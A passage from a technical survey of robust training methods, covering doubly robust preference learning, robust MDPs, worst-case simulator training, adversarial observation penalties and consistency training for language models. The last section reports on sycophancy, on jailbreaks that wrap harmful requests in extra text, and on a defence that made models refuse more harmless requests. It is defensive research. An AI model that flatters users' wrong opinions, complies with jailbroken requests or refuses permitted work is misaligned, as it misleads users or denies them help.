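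The method computes a predicted loss by averaging over both possible labels, weighted by the second model's probabilities. If π_ref did generate the data, the two predicted losses have the same average and cancel, which leaves the usual loss. If the second model is right, the real and predicted losses on the original pairs cancel on average, and the remaining predicted loss uses the correct preferences. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right.

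This guarantee assumes that the main reward model can represent the true preferences. When it can't, the method still reduces random error in the fitted reward, but with unlimited data it converges to the same imperfect reward model as ordinary training. Ye and colleagues show this in their bound, where the term for a wrong model is the same for both methods. Judges preferred the method's responses to the baselines' in 77–81% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

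*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to learning the policy. Its method is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. Neither method addresses a change in prompts, since both average over the prompts in the training data.

### Prompts absent from the training data

DRO is limited because reweighting a dataset can't add new prompts to it. If no training prompt is in Spanish, no reweighted mix will contain any Spanish. A KL or chi-squared set excludes Spanish prompts by definition, because both divergences become infinite when a mix includes prompts that the training data lacks. A total variation set can include them in theory, but the algorithm of Mandal and colleagues only reweights the examples in each batch.

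A small uncertainty set also limits how much weight the adversary can add to rare prompts. Suppose 1% of the training data is in Spanish. With the radii that Jin and colleagues used for spans, the adversary could raise this share to at most 2.7% under KL and 4.1% under chi-squared. Under total variation with ρ = 0.2, it could raise the share to 21%, but only in batches that contain Spanish, and a batch of 16 examples has an 85% chance of containing none.

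The objection is weaker when new prompts need the same skills as some of the old ones. If a few training prompts involve careful arithmetic, giving them more weight could improve the model's answers to arithmetic questions on topics that don't appear in the data. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss on new prompts, even ones absent from the data, if the model's loss on them is no higher than its loss on some mix in the set. Developers can't check this condition without examples of the new prompts, and if they had examples, they could add them to the training data.

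The experiments are consistent with this kind of transfer but don't establish it. The strongest evidence is the gains of 3 to 3.5 points on HH-RLHF, a dataset not used in training, but there was no matching test on data like the training set. On Spanish GSM8K, two methods gained only 0.8 and 1.6 points, compared with 5.5 and 4.1 on the English originals.

Wasserstein methods avoid the objection in principle, because they can move examples to regions the data don't cover. But their gradient penalty describes only small moves. Rewording a question may be a small move in embedding space, but switching to a new language or subject probably isn't. On HH-RLHF, where the ability to move examples should have helped, the Wasserstein versions of DPO and REBEL did slightly worse than the KL versions, which only reweight existing examples.

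## Penalties against perturbed inputs and changed environments

Developers prepare a policy for conditions missing from its training data, such as a slipperier floor or a new kind of misleading question, by changing the environment or the input during training, or by penalising the policy for reacting strongly to small changes.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. A robust MDP has a set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities, and an adversary picks the worst of them. If V(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy can secure from state s onwards, then:

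V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of {r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)}

Applying the right-hand side to any guess for V multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeating the step converges to V.

Suppose a robot earns 2 per step for running and 1 for walking, and earns nothing more once it falls. If running on a normal floor carries a 10% chance of a fall at each step and γ = 0.9, always running is worth V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 10.53. The adversary may double the chance of a fall.

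| Action | Reward | Chance of a fall, normal floor | Value | Chance of a fall, worst floor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 | 10% | 10.53 | 20% | 7.14 |
| Walk | 1 | 1% | 9.17 | 2% | 8.47 |

Ordinary training produces a policy that runs, while solving the robust equation produces one that walks. At V = 8.47, running for one step would be worth only 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 8.47 = 8.10. The robust policy loses 1.35 on a normal floor and gains 1.33 on the worst one, so it is a good choice only if bad floors are fairly likely or falls do harm that the reward leaves out.

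The equation assumes that the adversary chooses separately in each state, a property called rectangularity. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem can be NP-hard without it. But real unknowns are often shared between states. A robot has one weight, yet a rectangular set may include a robot that is heavy when it climbs and light when it needs grip. This makes the policy too cautious, for the same reason that assuming a separate adversary for each response is more pessimistic than assuming a shared one.

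### From uncertain transitions to a penalty

Solving a minimisation problem in every state at every step is slow. Derman and colleagues avoid it when the uncertainty set is a ball, meaning all the rewards within distance α_r of the estimated ones and all the transitions within distance α_P. The worst case for policy π then equals the ordinary value equation minus two penalties:

α_r ‖π_s‖ + γ α_P ‖V‖ ‖π_s‖

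Here ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities in state s. It is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and smallest for one that chooses uniformly. The reward term depends only on the policy, like the penalties for worst-case rewards discussed earlier. The transition term also depends on the values V, because a change in where the robot ends up matters more when more future reward depends on it.

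In the example, a radius of 0.1 for running gives V = 2 + 0.81V − 0.09V, so V is again 7.14. A radius of 0.01 for walking gives 8.47. On a 5 × 5 grid world, Derman and colleagues got the same values with the penalties as with the minimisation, but evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds with the minimisation.

The ball behind the simple formula includes changes that don't add up to zero, so the altered numbers may not be probabilities. If being upright and being fallen were both worth 10, moving probability between them would change nothing, but at a radius of 0.1 the formula would still deduct 1.27. The convergence proof also needs a very small α_P. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 states, the limit is about 0.0003. α_P must also be below the smallest transition probability from the state, which is zero whenever some other state can't be reached in one step. The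 proof doesn't cover values outside these limits, though the calculation may still work there, as it does for running in the example.

### Entropy and changed dynamics

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, needs no uncertainty set at all. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, argue that it nevertheless protects against some changes in dynamics. Their argument turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. For a task with T steps and positive rewards:

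log E_new[total reward] ≥ log T + E_old[(1/T) Σ log r − Σ log(p_old/p_new)]

This follows from writing the average under the new transition probabilities as a reweighted average under the old ones, then using the fact that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. A transition that becomes rarer in the new environment then acts like a deduction from the reward, and an entropy bonus gives some protection against such deductions.

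Eysenbach and Levine state a lower bound on the worst case over a set of similar dynamics, which grows with the policy's entropy. The bound applies when training replaces the designers' reward r with a pessimistic version, (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes losses count for more than equal gains. The entropy term requires a model of the environment, unless the noise is the same everywhere.

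The bound as printed is too strong, however. For a single step with two equally likely actions, two equally likely next states and a reward that is always 1, the formula guarantees a value of 4, but the reward plus the policy's entropy is 1.69 under any dynamics. The theorem is therefore better read as an account of why entropy might help than as a usable guarantee.

The experiments support the general idea. Eysenbach and Levine had a simulated arm insert a peg into a hole and searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Policies trained with and without entropy regularisation both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. Only the entropy-regularised policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that. The regularised policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary one always took the same route. In a pushing task, only the policy with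 the largest entropy coefficient withstood large disturbances, so the small entropy bonuses that many developers add for exploration may give little protection.

### Training on the worst simulated environments

A designer with a simulator can sample environments instead of describing a set of them. Domain randomisation draws new masses, friction and other settings for each episode and maximises the average reward. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximises the average over only the worst fraction ε of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk. This equals the worst-case average reward when an adversary can change how common each outcome is, but can make none more than 1/ε times as common.

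In each iteration, EPOpt samples 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates it on the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest rewards, which is 24 episodes at ε = 0.1. For the first 100 iterations it trains on all the episodes, because discarding the high-reward ones too early can prevent the policy from finding a good strategy. Since the policy runs only once in each simulator, a low reward may reflect either a hard environment or bad luck in an easy one.

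The table gives the returns of a simulated robot over a grid of physical settings.

| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 | 646 |
| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

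Varying the simulator accounts for most of the improvement in the mean. Concentrating on the worst tenth of episodes then more than doubles the 10th percentile but lowers the mean by 5%. Narrowing the focus to the worst twentieth lowers both figures, probably because too few episodes remain to learn from.

Later work reports the same gains and drawbacks. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) chooses training environments by predicting which settings will be hard. In a lunar-landing game with varying engine strength, this improved the average over the worst tenth by more than 40% compared with training for the average. But *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) finds that two methods aimed directly at the worst quarter of returns learn less from successes. *Safe Continual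 Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies trained with wide randomisation as robust but inefficient in the real world, even without a focus on the worst cases, and adapts them after deployment.

### Smoothness under perturbed observations

A faulty sensor leaves the world unchanged but gives the policy the wrong picture of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this with an adversary that replaces the true state s with a nearby state ŝ from a set B(s). The policy acts on ŝ while the environment continues from s. They add this penalty to the training loss:

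κ Σ over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

This penalty compares the policy with itself on two inputs, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model on the same input. For a robot whose actions are Gaussian with fixed variance, the KL is half the squared distance between the two mean actions, measured in standard deviations. A perturbation that moves the mean by one standard deviation gives a KL of 0.5.

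A theorem motivates the penalty by showing that an adversary can reduce the policy's value by at most 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward per step, times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions with and without the perturbation. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is about 19,800. Since the loss can never exceed 200 times the largest reward, the bound is informative only if no perturbation shifts more than about 1% of the action probability, and real policies are unlikely to be that smooth.

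The inner maximum is awkward to compute. At ŝ = s the KL is zero and so is its gradient, so ordinary gradient ascent never leaves the starting point. Zhang and colleagues use two solutions:

- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each ascent step. It finds a bad perturbation but may miss the worst one.
- Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit in the network with simpler bounds and carries them through to the output. The result is an upper bound on the KL for every ŝ in the set, so minimising it also limits the true maximum.

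Before this, researchers had mostly trained agents directly on attacked observations. With PPO on the Hopper robot, that cut the return without any attack from 3,168 to 174 or less. The penalty did much better. A version for Atari games also worked. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The penalised agent still scored 21.

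Attacks later became stronger. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, alternating between it and the policy. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) says the 2020 methods weren't robust enough against such attacks. Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation, according to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026).

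*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance is lost with full worst-case training. The next table compares these results with those for the 2020 penalty with Langevin dynamics. "Attacked" is the lowest return under any of the attacks in that study.

| Study and task | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust training, clean | Robust, attacked |
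|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Li and colleagues, Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Li and colleagues, Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| Li and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
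| Li and colleagues, Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

On Hopper, an ordinary agent scored 734 under attack in 2020 and 79 in 2025, with perturbations of the same size. The attacked scores from 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how the penalised policies would do against the later attacks. The penalty didn't reduce clean returns in these tasks, whereas worst-case training cut them by 32% to 72%.

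Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the difficulty of optimisation, not to a conflict between the two goals. They assume that no perturbation changes which action is best. A policy that is optimal with and without the adversary then exists, but a strong adversary creates many poor local optima where training gets stuck. Their method varies the adversary's strength and consistently beat plain worst-case training. This assumption excludes cases where robustness requires giving up some performance without the adversary, such as when a car can't tell from its GPS reading which side of a wall it is on.

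Other results suggest that the loss of clean return is avoidable in some tasks. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), PPO on Walker2d had a clean return of 3,895 and a worst attacked return of 540. Alternating training with a learned adversary raised these to 3,948 and 2,359.

### Consistency training for language models

Developers can apply some of the reinforcement learning methods described so far directly to language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), for example, applies domain randomisation to agents that use software tools, introducing noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools instead of varying friction and mass. Much of the work on misleading prompts uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

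*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both failures as inconsistency. A sycophantic model answers a plain question correctly but changes its answer when the user mentions a wrong opinion. A jailbroken model refuses a plain harmful request but complies when extra text surrounds it. In both cases the model already behaves well on the plain prompt x, so its own answer to x can serve as the training target for the altered prompt x′.

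Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, samples an answer y from the starting model given x, then fine-tunes the model to produce y given x′. The loss is −log π(y|x′). Averaged over the sampled answers, this is a constant plus:

KL(π_start(·|x) ‖ π(·|x′))

BCT is therefore close to the smoothness penalty of 2020, but without the inner maximum, so it protects against the alterations that developers thought to include rather than the worst ones in a set. One advantage of BCT is that it fixes the target at the starting model's answers, so the model can't become consistent by answering everything the same way. The smoothness penalty allows this, because it is zero for a policy that ignores its input.

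Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the network's internal activations on the two prompts. The penalty applies only to the text that ends both prompts, because matching every position made training diverge. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds similar losses for two other parts of the network and finds them competitive with BCT and ACT.

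To reduce sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on several sets of questions, then tested them on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. BCT and ACT worked about equally well. Neither harmed accuracy on the plain questions, and BCT raised it slightly on the two 27-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 did worse. The smallest model improved only partly, avoiding the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after ACT. When the researchers copied the plain prompt's activations directly into the network, the figure was 86%.

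BCT worked much better against jailbreaks but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each column averaged over two test sets.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT reduced the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one attack set. Models trained with DPO to prefer the plain prompt's answer over the altered prompt's answer were often as safe as those trained with BCT, but they answered fewer harmless requests.

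The figures for harmless requests come from only 191 prompts, and the 95% interval for BCT runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. All the prompts look harmful, so the figures exaggerate how often an ordinary user would be refused. Irpan and colleagues selected the final models by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other settings lost less helpfulness but improved safety less. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would prevent the excess refusals, but they didn't test this. Their measure records only whether the model answered, not how good the answer was.

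Training on the model's own samples may do less damage to its capabilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lets the model respond to the altered prompt, then trains it towards what the same model would say given the plain prompt. Reinforcement learning, which also trains on the policy's current responses, caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

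Consistency training copies a model's existing behaviour, including its faults. In the running example, a policy that gives the padded response C 70% of the time under every wording of the prompt incurs no consistency penalty. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only jailbreak prompts whose plain versions the model had refused, but this requires someone to judge the plain answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for making self-consistency a general training goal, acknowledges that consistency training can increase sycophancy in models built for controlled tests. The designers must also know which cues are irrelevant. A user's opinion shouldn't change the answer to a sum, but it should change a restaurant recommendation. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ignore too much.

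### Robustness to changes outside training

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested whether EPOpt makes a policy robust to changes it did not encounter in training. They varied the Hopper's friction, damping and inertia but kept its torso mass fixed. The resulting policy handled a wide range of masses, though not as wide as when mass was varied too. All four parameters affect how the robot balances, which may be why varying three of them made the policy more robust to changes in the fourth.

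*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, testing 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but only 5.1 under the most severe, where a designer would most need the advantage.

A method's intended purpose poorly predicted which changes it handled best. The method that performed best against altered actions, for instance, had been trained against false observations. Domain randomisation of the robot's physics did best both under changed physics and when actions arrived late. Robustness carried over well in these cases, but combinations of changes were much harder. When Chen and colleagues applied several at once, the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores.

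A policy can also earn high reward while breaking safety limits. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered conditions, domain randomisation matched the best method's task performance, but none of its episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain. A method that also penalised uncertain safety costs stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

The size of a perturbation can be a poor measure of how much it harms performance, which is a problem for every uncertainty set that consists of all changes within some distance. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. Blurring altered the images by 13% and cut performance to a third of normal, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance.

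*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested a different kind of carry-over, from familiar tasks to new ones. It fine-tuned a robot policy on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, then tested the policy on other tasks under the same families of change. The training was supervised, with no worst-case term. Average success was 70.1%, compared with 28.0% to 47.9% for existing policies. That average hides a large difference between kinds of change, with 91.7% success when the robot's starting position changed but only 20.8% when the camera's calibration changed.

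There is less evidence on carry-over for language models. The sycophancy tests used new questions but the same kind of cue, a user who suggests a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues combined familiar and unfamiliar attacks in a single score, so it doesn't show how much protection extends to the unfamiliar ones. The on-policy study trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on another 100 in the same format. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* extends the approach to four more problems, including attempts to wear a model down over a long conversation. Training against each problem is useful, but a deployed model will also face attacks that nobody has written a training set for.
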